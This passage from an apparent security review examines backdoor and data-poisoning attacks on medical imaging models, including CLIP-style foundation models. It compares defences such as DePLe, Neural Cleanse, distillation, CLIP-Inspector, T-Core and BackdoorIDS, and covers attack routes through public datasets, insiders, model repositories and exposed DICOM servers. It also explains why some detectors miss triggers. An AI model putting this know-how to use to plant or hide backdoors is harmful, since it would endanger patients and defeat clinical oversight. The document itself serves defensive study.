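DePLe, the defence proposed in *BAPLe++*, is for a developer who has received a possibly poisoned prompt but trusts the medical foundation model it belongs to. It requires a small set of clean, labelled scans. The developer keeps the suspect prompt for reference and trains a new one from a fresh start, making this total small:

error on clean scans − average squared distance between the new and old class vectors

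The first term trains the new prompt to classify scans. The second moves the new prompt's class vectors away from the old ones, which the attacker had positioned to attract triggered scans.

Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four methods that require no training and alter each scan before classification. The table includes one of them, heavy JPEG compression. Attack success excludes scans that already belong to the target class.

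| Model | Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DePLe | Attack success, JPEG | Clean accuracy, DePLe | Clean accuracy, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 99.6% | 5.1% | 55.1% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.5% | 33.4% | 46.0% | 68.0% | 59.0% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.1% | 19.2% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 46.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 100.0% | 54.4% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 73.8% |
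| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.9% | 30.8% | 79.4% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.6% | 42.5% | 83.7% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| PLIP | Kather | 98.2% | 21.2% | 55.5% | 94.3% | 84.6% |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 96.4% | 46.6% | 74.2% | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 96.8% | 36.9% | 87.4% | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 95.5% | 66.6% | 45.3% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 90.5% | 51.6% | 68.7% | 86.9% | 72.3% |
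| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 82.0% | 66.4% | 60.2% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

For MedCLIP on COVID images, DePLe reduced attack success to 5.1%, leaving no measurable backdoor effect. The model's ordinary mistakes alone would produce a rate of roughly 17% if it were equally accurate on both classes. For QuiltNet on DigestPath, DePLe only reduced attack success from 82.0% to 66.4%, while JPEG compression reduced it further and gave higher clean accuracy. Averaged over the twelve settings, DePLe reduced attack success from 96% to 40%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 66%.

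Pixel deflection, another of the four alterations, reduced PLIP's clean accuracy on DigestPath from 90.2% to 53.9% and raised attack success from 96.8% to 99.8%.

A developer who has clean labelled scans could delete the suspect prompt and train a new one on them. Keeping the infected prompt is justified only if DePLe works better than this simple alternative. Khan and colleagues report that DePLe's gain in clean accuracy disappears when they drop the infected prompt from the training objective, but their main comparison does not include attack success for that case.

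Khan and colleagues did not test DePLe against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. They left this to future work. An attacker who expected DePLe could try to find noise that misleads the encoder whichever prompt the developer uses. Khan and colleagues also found that the image features of BAPLe's triggered images do not form a single cluster, so activation clustering may work poorly against this attack.

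### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse needs the trained classifier and some clean images, but not the training data. It assumes that if a classifier has a patch backdoor, a small patch is enough to push every image into the attacker's target class, whereas pushing every image into any other class takes large changes.

1. For one class t, start with a pattern and a mask, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image.
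2. Adjust both to make the following total small over the clean images, where λ sets the penalty for a large mask:

   loss(f(image with pattern), t) + λ · size of mask

3. Repeat this for every class and compare the mask sizes.
4. Calculate how far each mask size is from the median:

   anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median of those differences)

A class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 counts as a likely target.

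Matsuo and Takemoto ran Neural Cleanse on InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 student models built from their backdoored ImageNet teachers. Both designs had kept the backdoor on all four tasks. The anomaly index stayed below the detection threshold of 2 in every test, so the method missed all the backdoors, including those in the chest X-ray models.

The chest X-ray result is the only one the standard formula can give for two classes. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both differ from it by the same amount. The index is therefore 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, whether the masks cover 10 and 100 pixels or 1 and 10,000. Matsuo and Takemoto say they modified the published tool but don't describe the change, so their calculation may have differed. Under the standard rule, however, no two-class classifier can fail the test. A developer would need another comparison, such as mask sizes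 from students of a teacher known to be clean.

The aerial photographs had five classes, so the failure of Neural Cleanse there is better evidence against the method. The paper suggests that the trigger was too small, at less than 0.05% of the image compared with about 1% in the original Neural Cleanse tests. But the method looks for unusually small masks, so a tiny trigger should stand out if the search finds it. The search probably never found the white square used as the trigger.

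Neural Cleanse also did poorly against Poison-then-Hide. Jin and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 models that sort aerial photographs into 45 classes. It raised no false alarms on ten clean models, but it missed all five tampered teachers and four of the five students. For the one student it flagged, the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

DECREE, a related method, examines the encoder and needs no class labels. It searches for a small patch that gives every image nearly the same internal vector. It missed all ten tampered models. Both methods look for a compact trigger, but Poison-then-Hide spreads a faint pattern over the whole image.

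### Pruning and distillation on poisoned teachers

Other defences try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Fine-Pruning deletes the parts of a network that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger. Jin and colleagues removed the least active 20% of channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature) from each of the later convolutional layers.

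Distillation trains one network to imitate another. MIMIC, the version Jin and colleagues tested, needs a clean encoder to imitate and works in three steps.

1. Estimate how much each layer of the encoder contributes to its final output, and give the more informative layers more weight.
2. Show clean images to both encoders.
3. Train the suspect encoder until its output vectors match the clean encoder's, and its layers respond to the same regions of the image.

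The clean encoder has no special response to the trigger, so training the suspect encoder to imitate it should gradually overwrite the suspect encoder's response. This isn't guaranteed, because the training images contain no triggers, and the two encoders could agree on all of those images but still differ on images with the trigger.

The table gives results for Poison-then-Hide on aerial photographs, not medical images. The photographs fall into 45 classes, so the attack success rates are close to flip rates. Jin and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for distillation.

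| Treatment of the ResNet-50 model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the teacher, no defence | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Prune the teacher, then fine-tune | 92.2% | 60.5% |
| Prune the student | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| Prune the student, then fine-tune again | 92.4% | 47.6% |
| Distil the teacher from a clean encoder, then fine-tune | – | 19.9% |
| Distil the teacher from a pruned encoder, then fine-tune | – | 47.5% |
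| Distil the student from a clean encoder | – | 0.3% |
| Distil the student from a clean encoder, then fine-tune again | – | 6.7% |
| Distil the student from a pruned encoder | – | 2.9% |
| Distil the student from a pruned encoder, then fine-tune again | – | 25.1% |

Pruning before fine-tuning left most of the backdoor in place. Pruning after fine-tuning reduced attack success more, but also lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. A second round of fine-tuning restored the accuracy, but also much of the backdoor.

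After distillation, attack success was below 4% in every case before the backdoor returned. For the teachers, this low figure doesn't show that distillation worked, because Jin and colleagues had already hidden the backdoor. The untreated teacher responded to the trigger only 0.01% of the time, compared with 0.3% or 3.8% after distillation. The more important measure is how well the trigger works after the developer fine-tunes the model. The rebound to 47.5% came from imitating a pruned encoder, which stood in for a clean one, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 73%.

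Distillation worked much better when the encoder was actually clean, but a developer who has such an encoder could simply build the student from it. Distillation makes sense mainly if the suspect teacher has useful abilities that the clean encoder lacks, and it might erase those abilities along with the backdoor.

### An effective repair for CLIP models

CLIP-Inspector is the only defence that clearly succeeded against Poison-then-Hide. It is designed for CLIP models adapted by prompt learning. Like Neural Cleanse, it tries to reconstruct a trigger, using images unrelated to the model's task. If it flags the model, the developer can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model.

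Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to fully fine-tuned CLIP models. It flagged all five models they tested, and repair reduced the real trigger's success rate from about 60% to 2.15%, roughly the share of images that one of 45 classes would receive with no trigger. Accuracy on clean images stayed essentially the same, at 95.07%. These results are also for aerial photographs. Jin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean CLIP models, so the five detections are little evidence of how well the detector separates backdoored models from clean ones, but the repair result doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate.

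The method is promising for medical foundation models, many of which share CLIP's design, but it would not help with an ordinary ResNet pneumonia classifier.

MARTINI also reconstructs triggers, then trains the model to answer correctly when they are present. It did much worse on ResNet-50, where clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 62.0% while attack success stayed above 99%. After fine-tuning, the trigger still worked 81.5% of the time. Reconstructing a trigger is therefore not enough unless the reconstruction is close to the attacker's trigger.

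### Building a student from trusted parts

Zhang and colleagues propose Trusted Core (T-Core), a defence for developers who trust neither their teacher model nor their training images. It identifies a few images that are very probably clean, then expands that set. Most other defences try to identify what the attacker altered, and fail if the attack doesn't behave as expected.

1. **Choose seed images.** Train a classifier on all the data and group each class by its activations at several layers. A seed image must belong to the largest group at every layer and keep many of the same neighbours from layer to layer.
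2. **Expand the set.** Train the network to get the seed images wrong while it continues to learn the rest. Images that it then also gets wrong probably resemble the seeds, so add those with the largest errors.
3. **Filter the encoder.** Use the clean set to make the network unlearn and then recover the task, and identify which channels the clean task relies on.
4. **Train the student.** Start from the trusted images and channels, then add more images as the model improves.

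Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, none of them medical, and report that it outperformed all 14 defences they compared it with. It is attractive to small developers because it needs no separate clean dataset and avoids training the whole encoder.

The method assumes that altered images are a minority in every class. A rare diagnosis could break this assumption even at a modest poisoning rate, for the same reason that it could defeat spectral signatures. Very small datasets also limit the method, since a class of 32 images may contain only one or two that meet the strict standard for seeds.

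### Filtering incoming scans

A hospital could instead check each scan as it arrives. Explanation maps are one way to do this, but they miss triggers spread across the whole image. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic filter that needs only the scan and the encoder. The filter is based on the idea that an active trigger dominates the encoder's output, so covering other parts of the image changes that output little until enough of the trigger is covered.

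1. Divide the image into 256 patches and cover them one at a time, in random order.
2. Pass each version through the encoder, up to the point where three quarters of the patches are covered. This gives about 190 output vectors.
3. Measure how far apart the first five vectors are, and multiply that distance by a fixed factor to set the radius for clustering.
4. Group all the vectors using that radius. One cluster means the image is probably clean, while two or more suggest a trigger.

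As more of a clean image disappears, the vectors should change gradually. If the image contains a trigger, they should barely change until the trigger stops working, then change abruptly.

| Attack and model | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 0.03 s |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.03 s |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a ResNet | 93.1% | 28.4% | 0.22 s |
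| BadCLIP, CLIP with a transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 0.20 s |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.2 s |

None of these tests used medical images, and the false-alarm rates would be hard to accept in a hospital. If 10 of 10,000 scans carried a trigger, a filter that worked as well as it did on the CLIP transformer would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 2,570 clean ones. A radiologist could read the flagged scans without the classifier's help, so patients would not necessarily be harmed, but the classifier would no longer save time on about a quarter of the scans.

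Huang and colleagues report that using more of the early vectors in step 3 can bring false alarms close to zero but somewhat lowers the detection rate. The best setting may differ for scans. In an X-ray with one small nodule, covering the nodule could cause a sudden jump even without a trigger, while covering black background may change almost nothing. The filter failed completely on the CLIP transformer when Huang and colleagues saved images at a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100.

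### What small clinics lack

Each defence depends on resources that a small clinic may not have.

| Defence | What the clinic needs | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | All the training images, their labels and the model's activations | Too few altered images to form a recognisable group |
| Neural Cleanse | The model's weights, clean images and computing power to search each class | The standard rule cannot flag a two-class model |
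| Distillation with MIMIC | A clean encoder of a similar kind | A clinic that has one hardly needs the suspect teacher |
| DePLe | A trusted foundation model and some clean labelled scans | The labels take expert time, and the foundation model may not be trustworthy |
| T-Core | The encoder, the training images and staff who can run a long procedure | Small or rare classes provide few seed images |
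| BackdoorIDS | The encoder and a fast graphics processor | Someone has to read the scans it flags |

Data inspection has particular trouble when only a few images are poisoned. The smallest X-ray attack that Tamang tested used 47 altered images, but poisoning 5% of a 64-image dataset takes only three. Three poisoned images are unlikely to form a cluster that anyone could distinguish from images of three unusual patients.

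A clinic that buys a finished classifier cannot run any of the methods in the table if the vendor supplies neither the training images nor the weights. It could still compress or blur incoming scans, but the results of defences of this kind varied widely in the DePLe tests.

Clinics also cannot tell whether a repair has worked, because they do not know the trigger and can measure only clean accuracy. Researchers know the trigger, so they can measure how often it succeeds before and after the repair. A clinic would judge the pruned and re-tuned student fully repaired, even though its backdoor still works almost half the time.

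### Why defences need outside testing

The favourable results for DePLe, T-Core and BackdoorIDS all come from the teams that designed the methods and chose the attacks, datasets and settings for the tests. For BackdoorIDS, Huang and colleagues chose the clustering factor by experiment, setting it to 5 for smaller networks and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. DePLe's published results cover only one attack, BAPLe, and some of the same people developed both.

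Results for DeDe, another input filter, can vary greatly depending on who tests it. DeDe trains a second network to rebuild images from the encoder's output and flags those it rebuilds badly. Huang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged between 18% and 30% of clean images, while Jin and colleagues found that it rejected 79% of clean images with ResNet-50 and 89% with CLIP. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the trigger also still worked on most of the triggered images that DeDe let through. The two teams used different attacks and datasets, and neither was neutral, since one was promoting a rival filter and the other an attack.

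The CLIP-Inspector result deserves extra weight because Jin and colleagues had an incentive to show that their attack survived, yet they reported that CLIP-Inspector defeated it. However, they did not redesign the attack to evade CLIP-Inspector, as a determined attacker would.

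## Whether an attacker could get the access the experiments assume

Researchers who test a backdoor usually play every part. They tamper with the training images or the teacher, build the student, and add the trigger to the test scans themselves. A real attacker needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to mark a patient's scan, possibly years later and in a different building. The chance of getting both is a product:

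P(both) = P(backdoor planted) × P(trigger placed, if the backdoor is planted)

An outsider with a one-in-ten chance at each step would succeed at both once in a hundred attempts. A hospital employee whose job gives access to both training data and patients' scans has much better odds. No one seems to have measured these probabilities. The field evidence consists of studies of how open each route is, and reports of incidents that resemble part of an attack.

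### Public image collections

How easily an outsider can tamper with public data depends on whether the collection is still growing. Once a university has released a fixed set of scans, an attacker must either alter the copy that a developer downloads or have contributed scans before the release. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), then at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, write in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that the chance of targeted tampering "may be very small" when developers assemble their own dataset and include some public data. They are more worried about ready-made datasets, because even an honest publisher cannot be sure that nobody altered the data earlier. They also cite datasets in which up to 30% of the labels were wrong by accident. In data like that, an attacker's false labels would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes.

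According to *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, the pathology model PLIP was trained on OpenPath, a set of 208,414 pairs of images and text from medical Twitter and other public sources. *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks* similarly describes the data as hospital pathology images that people had posted on Twitter with accompanying text. Anyone with a Twitter account could post, so an attacker would not have had to break into anything.

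An attacker may not need many posts. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, 300 poisoned examples were enough. That number would make up 0.14% of OpenPath, and one person posting daily would reach 300 in ten months.

Such an attack faces several obstacles, however. The attacker has to post before the developers collect their data, and the posts have to pass OpenPath's curation. Pathologists who see a tumour captioned as normal tissue may well correct it in public. Social media sites also tend to compress images, which could damage a faint trigger. There is no sign that anyone poisoned OpenPath this way, but an attacker could have tried, and could try again whenever developers gather medical images from social media.

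### Hospital data, insiders and contractors

Strangers cannot get into a hospital's own archive, but many employees can. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document patient records, data analysts and research coordinators as possible insiders. They assume such a person can add altered samples during normal work but cannot touch the model's code, the training computers or the system in use. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders. That figure covers all kinds of attack, so it is weak evidence about tampering with training data.

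The listed jobs give different opportunities. A technician can change how a scan looks, but the label usually comes from a radiologist's report or a biopsy. Unless the technician can change the label too, the practical option is to mark scans that will be labelled normal anyway. The network is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the lungs in those scans already look normal. A data analyst or research coordinator who prepares the training set can change both image and label, as most of the experiments assume. Probably far fewer people could therefore carry out the standard attack than handle scans.

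Abtahi and colleagues also describe a scenario in which outsiders poison the data by posing as patients. A group makes coordinated visits with scripted medical histories, at a cost of $50,000 to $200,000, and an AI note-taking system writes the false histories into records later used to train other models. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario their lowest confidence rating and note that it has no precedent. This attack would be harder with images, since the visitors would need suitable scans and could not control the labels.

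When several hospitals pool their data, more insiders can contribute, but each can reach only part of it. Some groups instead use federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own scans and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This keeps patients' images private, but it also prevents the other hospitals from inspecting them. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes checking the data harder still by limiting how far anyone can compare records across institutions. They estimate, based on their judgement rather than an observed delay, that a poisoned contribution could go unnoticed for more than a year.

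Contractors could get access by labelling data or training the model. Berghoff and colleagues include labelling, whether by employees or outside workers, among the steps an attacker could exploit. A company hired to run the training could carry out even the most demanding attacks, such as BAPLe's joint training of prompt and trigger or the disguised attack on PIP-Net. But the developer knows who did the work, so a registered company under contract has more to lose than someone who uploads a file anonymously.

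### Harmful uploads to model repositories

A model repository is a website where people publish trained networks for others to download. Wang and colleagues warned in 2020 that such sites often lacked proper vetting and hosted many variants of the same network, which makes a harmful one hard to spot. People have since uploaded harmful models to Hugging Face, one of the best-known repositories, but in the documented cases the harm came from program code, not the weights.

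The code can get in through pickle, a common file format for models. A pickle file stores a model as instructions that a computer carries out to rebuild it when loading the file. An attacker can add their own instructions. Goodin (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, reported that the security firm JFrog had found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions when loaded. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, researchers at another firm, ReversingLabs, later found models that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* adds that the site removed the files quickly after the researchers reported them.

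In these news stories, "backdoor" means secret access to a computer, not a hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Weights are numbers and run no commands, so a scanner that looks for harmful instructions would find nothing wrong with a teacher prepared by Poison-then-Hide. The reports do show that people upload malicious models to public sites, which makes it more plausible that someone would upload altered weights. They also suggest an indirect route, since someone who controls a developer's computer could alter the training data or weights stored on it, but none of the three reports describes this happening.

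After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

An attacker who uploads an altered teacher still needs developers to choose it. Most developers can get standard ImageNet networks from a well-known publisher, so a stranger's copy needs some attraction, such as a claim of better results on X-rays. Developers may be easier to deceive with an altered specialised medical model, because they have fewer similar models to compare it with. An attacker who works for a trusted publisher, or takes over its account, doesn't need to persuade developers to use an unfamiliar source.

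Abtahi and colleagues describe this last possibility as a poisoned commercial foundation model that reaches 50 to 200 institutions at once. They suggest that a government, a competitor or an employee of the vendor could poison it. They base this scenario partly on SolarWinds, a software company whose updates attackers secretly altered to reach its customers. That attack is good evidence that a trusted supplier can spread tampered software, but it doesn't show whether anyone would go to the same trouble to alter a model's weights.

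### Reaching scans through the hospital network

Mirsky and colleagues tested how hard it is for an outsider to access scans inside a working hospital. With the hospital's permission, they waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors of the radiology department, then connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network that carries its images. Installing the device took 30 seconds, and they could then reach it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

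To check that it worked, they scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes, they also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The device's position matters for a backdoor because anything added between the scanner and the archive is already in the image when a classifier or a radiologist opens it. Mirsky and colleagues tested only one hospital, though, and had to enter the building. They also learned that hospitals do not commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because older equipment cannot handle it. Their result may therefore apply to many hospitals, but it does not show how many would have noticed the intruder.

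People can reach some medical images without entering the hospital. Hospitals store and exchange images using a standard called DICOM, and thousands of DICOM servers respond to connections from the public internet. Ridley (2015), in *Image security remains 'significant global problem'*, reported an early count by Oleg Pianykh of Harvard Medical School. Mirsky and colleagues made a quick count with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, also used Shodan, at the end of 2025. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, ran their own scan of the internet.

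| Count | Date | Servers | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridley | 2015 | Nearly 2,800 | No firewall; about 700 accepted connections from outside |
| Mirsky and colleagues | 2019 | 1,849 | Imaging servers listed by Shodan |
| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | 3,627 | Servers listed by Shodan, after checks for false results |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 | Servers that accepted a connection without a password, after removal of decoys |

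The fairest comparison over time is the number of servers that accepted connections, which rose more than fivefold, from about 700 in 2015 to 3,979 in 2026. Some of that rise may come from the method, since Yaben and colleagues tried five network ports and up to five different server names per address.

Decoys also distort these counts. Security researchers run fake imaging servers to attract attackers. Yaben and colleagues found 6,646 addresses that initially looked like imaging servers, but 2,625 were decoys or other false results. They treated the absence of a software identifier required by the DICOM standard as one warning sign. Nearly 1,200 of Huq and Alves's 3,627 servers gave no such identifier, so perhaps a third of them would fail this test. Yaben and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also exclude some genuine servers.

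Richer countries have exposed servers too. A third of the servers that Huq and Alves found were in the United States, and Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* reports more than 30 in the United Kingdom on a single port.

An open connection doesn't prove that an outsider could change a scan. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues only connected to each server and checked that it was working. They also installed six imaging products on their own computers, with the firewall off, and found that by default any program that completed a connection could use every operation, including storing files. Many of the exposed servers would probably accept an altered scan, then. To use one for a backdoor, the attacker would still have to know that the classifier takes its images from that server, and store the marked copy there before the classifier processes the scan. Huq and Alves found no directly exposed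 scanners, so an outsider could usually reach images only after the images had left the scanner.

The number of these servers that belong to hospitals is also uncertain. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals, and others to several clinics. About half of the services they found in January 2026 no longer responded in April. But they cite an earlier survey of 3,806 servers that held more than 16 million personal records, so it is unlikely that most of the exposed systems contain only test data.

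Yaben and colleagues also ran two decoy servers for 324 days. After they removed irrelevant traffic, 15 requests for the entire patient list remained. These came from three sources, with 12 from an academic institution that says it conducts only harmless network scans. Nobody tried to download images with the command the team looked for, and the paper reports no attempt to alter one. This is weak evidence that attackers have no interest in altering images. Shodan had recognised both servers as decoys, so a careful attacker could have avoided them. The commands they list for the decoy software also do not include storing a file, so an attempt to upload a marked image might have left no useful record.

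### Marking a scan without the network

Some people, including the patient, can change what a scan shows without breaking into anything. Mirsky and colleagues note that patients sometimes carry their scans to a hospital on a disc, and a patient could alter the files on the way or pay someone to do it. This would work with any digital trigger, even a faint one that covers the whole image, provided the hospital passes the imported scan to its classifier.

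A patient might also carry the trigger on their body, for example as an object that shows up on an X-ray. No one appears to have tested this on medical images. Nwadike and colleagues moved a black square around the image, but it looked identical every time, whereas a real object would vary in angle and brightness as well as position between scans.

Technicians have more control because they position the patient, choose the scanner's settings and place the left and right markers. A small deviation in any of these would look like normal variation. A technician also sees who the patient is, which is necessary for an attack on a particular person. But a small deviation used as a trigger, like a common object, would sometimes appear by accident.

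A scanner's supplier can change the software that turns measurements into images, so it could add a pattern to every scan or only to selected ones. Yang and colleagues' attack on raw CT measurements assumes this kind of access. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an outsider could get into the building by posing as a supplier's technician there to run a diagnostic test.

An attacker would not need to place a trigger if the backdoor responded to something that many scans already contain. Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical radiology attack works this way, since it affects certain groups of patients. A backdoor that responds to images from one make of scanner would too. This removes half of the access problem but makes the backdoor much easier to find, because the hospital's ordinary test images also contain the trigger. Berghoff and colleagues point out that an attack on a small part of the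 data lowers overall accuracy only slightly. But a developer who measured accuracy separately for each patient group or scanner would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

### Who would want to do it

The literature lists many possible motives, almost all of them imagined by researchers. Mirsky and colleagues list insurance fraud, falsified or sabotaged research, ransom, election interference, terrorism and murder, among others. Abtahi and colleagues consider goals such as harming particular groups of patients, sabotaging a hospital's AI system, damaging a competing health care provider, and personal gain. Most of these were meant as reasons to alter scans or poison data in general, which leaves open where a hidden trigger would help.

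The person who gains from insurance fraud often already has some control over the scan. Mirsky and colleagues describe a patient who buys disability insurance, claims to have been hurt, and adds evidence of an injury to their own scan. With a backdoored classifier, the patient would instead add a trigger, a mark that makes the classifier report the injury. A clinic that earns money from treatments could easily add the trigger to its patients' scans. The fraud works only if the insurer pays based on the classifier's output alone, because a doctor who looked at the scan would see no injury.

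Clinical trials fit somewhat better. Suppose a classifier decides whether each patient's tumour has responded to a drug. Someone with access to the scans could mark those of treated patients, and the drug would appear to work. The marks would barely change the images, so an auditor who compared them with the originals by eye might find nothing. In many trials, specialists also read the scans, and their readings would disagree with the classifier's.

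Sabotage needs the least precision. A competitor who wants a hospital's AI system to look unreliable does not care which patients it gets wrong, or whether the errors are missed diagnoses or false alarms. The white square in Matsuo and Takemoto's experiment, which pushed pneumonia classifiers towards a class determined by chance, would be enough. But a saboteur also has many easier methods, such as shutting the system down.

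### The objection that easier attacks exist

Someone who can put a trigger on a scan can usually change the scan in other ways. Mirsky and colleagues' own experiment supports this objection. They built a program that uses neural networks to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them, and hired three radiologists to read a mix of 70 altered and 30 genuine scans.

| Altered scans | Misread before the warning | Misread after the warning |
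|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumours removed | 94% | 87% |

An AI model for lung cancer screening was wrong about every patient whose scan had been altered, although nobody had tampered with the model. A backdoor is weaker than altering the scan in this way in one important respect, because its trigger leaves the tumour visible and fools only the classifier. The attack may fail if a radiologist also reads the scan. An attacker inside the hospital network would therefore seem to gain little from spending months poisoning a teacher model.

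A simple cost comparison shows when this reasoning holds. Let B be the cost of planting the backdoor, m the cost of marking one scan, d the cost of altering one scan directly, and n the number of scans. The backdoor is cheaper if

B + n · m < n · d

which, as long as m is smaller than d, means

n > B / (d − m)

If planting the backdoor takes 100 units of effort, marking a scan takes 1 and altering it directly takes 2, the backdoor saves effort overall after 100 scans. If direct alteration takes only 1.1 units, it saves effort after 1,000 scans. If marking a scan takes as much effort as altering it, the backdoor never saves effort.

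For an attacker on the hospital network, m and d are probably almost equal, since most of the effort goes into getting access. If they are, the objection is close to decisive. Mirsky and colleagues trained each of their two networks in 26 hours on one graphics card, and the finished program alters a scan in milliseconds.

A tampered teacher can reach dozens of hospitals, which spreads the effort of planting the backdoor over all of them. But the formula also contains m, and someone has to mark scans at each hospital for the backdoor to work there. Scale therefore makes the attack much more practical only if marking is easy everywhere, for instance because patients bring the trigger with them or because it already occurs in ordinary scans.

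Another reply is that an attacker can prepare the trigger in advance. A fixed pattern needs no computing when the scan is taken, and the person who adds it doesn't have to understand the image or the model. Mirsky and colleagues weaken this point, because they designed their program to run unsupervised, even on a network cut off from the internet. Preparation does make a difference for people with no digital access. A patient can carry an object in their pocket but cannot redraw a tumour in the scan, so for them d is practically infinite and m is close to zero. A backdoor has its clearest advantage over other attacks in this situation, but that advantage depends on untested physical triggers.

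A backdoor may also be harder to recognise as an attack than a falsified scan. If a scan shows a tumour that the patient does not have, an investigator would readily suspect tampering. A scan with a backdoor trigger still shows the patient's true condition, so the error looks like an ordinary classifier mistake. Abtahi and colleagues make a similar point about poisoned models in general, whose errors can resemble known differences in how well a system works for different groups. This helps an attacker most when the classifier's output has consequences before a person looks at the scan, such as when it decides which scans a radiologist reads first.

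For a single attack on a named patient, direct tampering is therefore still the better method for almost anyone who can access the scan electronically. Backdoors make more sense for attackers who supply models or data and expect to use the backdoor repeatedly, or who can influence what is scanned but cannot alter the file.

### The missing real case

Neither the server surveys nor the reports from model repositories describe a confirmed backdoor in a clinical imaging product. But neither was designed to find one, since the surveys counted servers and the repository scanners checked for harmful code. The lack of a confirmed case is evidence against such backdoors only to the extent that someone would have been likely to notice one.

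An error caused by a trigger is hard to notice among ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier sees 10,000 diseased scans a year and misses 5% of them. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down from 500 by about 22, so ten extra misses caused by a trigger would not stand out. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would have to suspect the model, still have the scans that contain the trigger, and get access to the weights, which vendors often keep private.

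Deliberate searches would be more informative, but only if the test works. If experts examined n randomly chosen products and found no backdoor, and if their test detects a share s of the backdoors that exist, they could be 95% confident that the true share of affected products is below roughly

3 / (n · s)

If a perfect test found nothing in 300 products, the upper limit on the share of products affected would be 1%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged only one of ten tampered networks. If a test that weak found nothing in the same 300 products, up to 10% could still be affected. Apparently no one has published such a search of clinical products, so even the 10% limit has not been established.

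The absence of a known case is evidence against frequent attacks with obvious triggers and against attacks that caused large numbers of wrong diagnoses at many hospitals, because somebody would probably have traced at least one. It is much weaker evidence against rare attacks on single patients, and hardly any evidence against a dormant backdoor in a shared teacher model, which would have done nothing that anyone could notice. But the difficulty of detecting backdoors is no reason to think that they are common, and the cost comparison suggests that most people with access to medical scans would have chosen an easier crime.

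## Controls on pretrained models and the rules for medical devices

None of the defences tested so far can reliably clear a teacher model of a backdoor. Developers can still check where the model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. These checks, called provenance controls, work well against someone who alters a published file, but not against a publisher who released a backdoored model.

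### Hashes, signatures and safe formats

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a different code. The developer calculates the hash of the downloaded teacher and compares it with the one the publisher posted. If they match, the download is almost certainly identical to the file the publisher hashed. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash next to it, so the developer should get the hash from another source, such as the publisher's paper.

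A digital signature links the hash to the publisher, who signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes over the publisher's account on a model repository still can't sign an altered model without the secret key.

Both checks confirm only that the file is the one the publisher released. If a publisher prepared a teacher with Poison-then-Hide and signed it, every developer's check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if a publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned images, as happened with the CLIP model that learned a backdoor from CC3M.

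People have uploaded pickle files with hidden commands that run when the file is loaded. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this because it holds only the weights and their names, shapes and number types. Converting a model to Safetensors does not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the format preserves every number. Conversion also changes the file's hash, so a developer should check the publisher's hash before converting and calculate a new one afterwards.

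| Problem | Hash from an independent source | Publisher's signature | Safe format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file on a copy site | Reveals it | Reveals it | No help |
| Someone took over the publisher's account and replaced the file | Reveals it, if the hash is older than the replacement | Reveals it, unless the attacker also has the key | No help |
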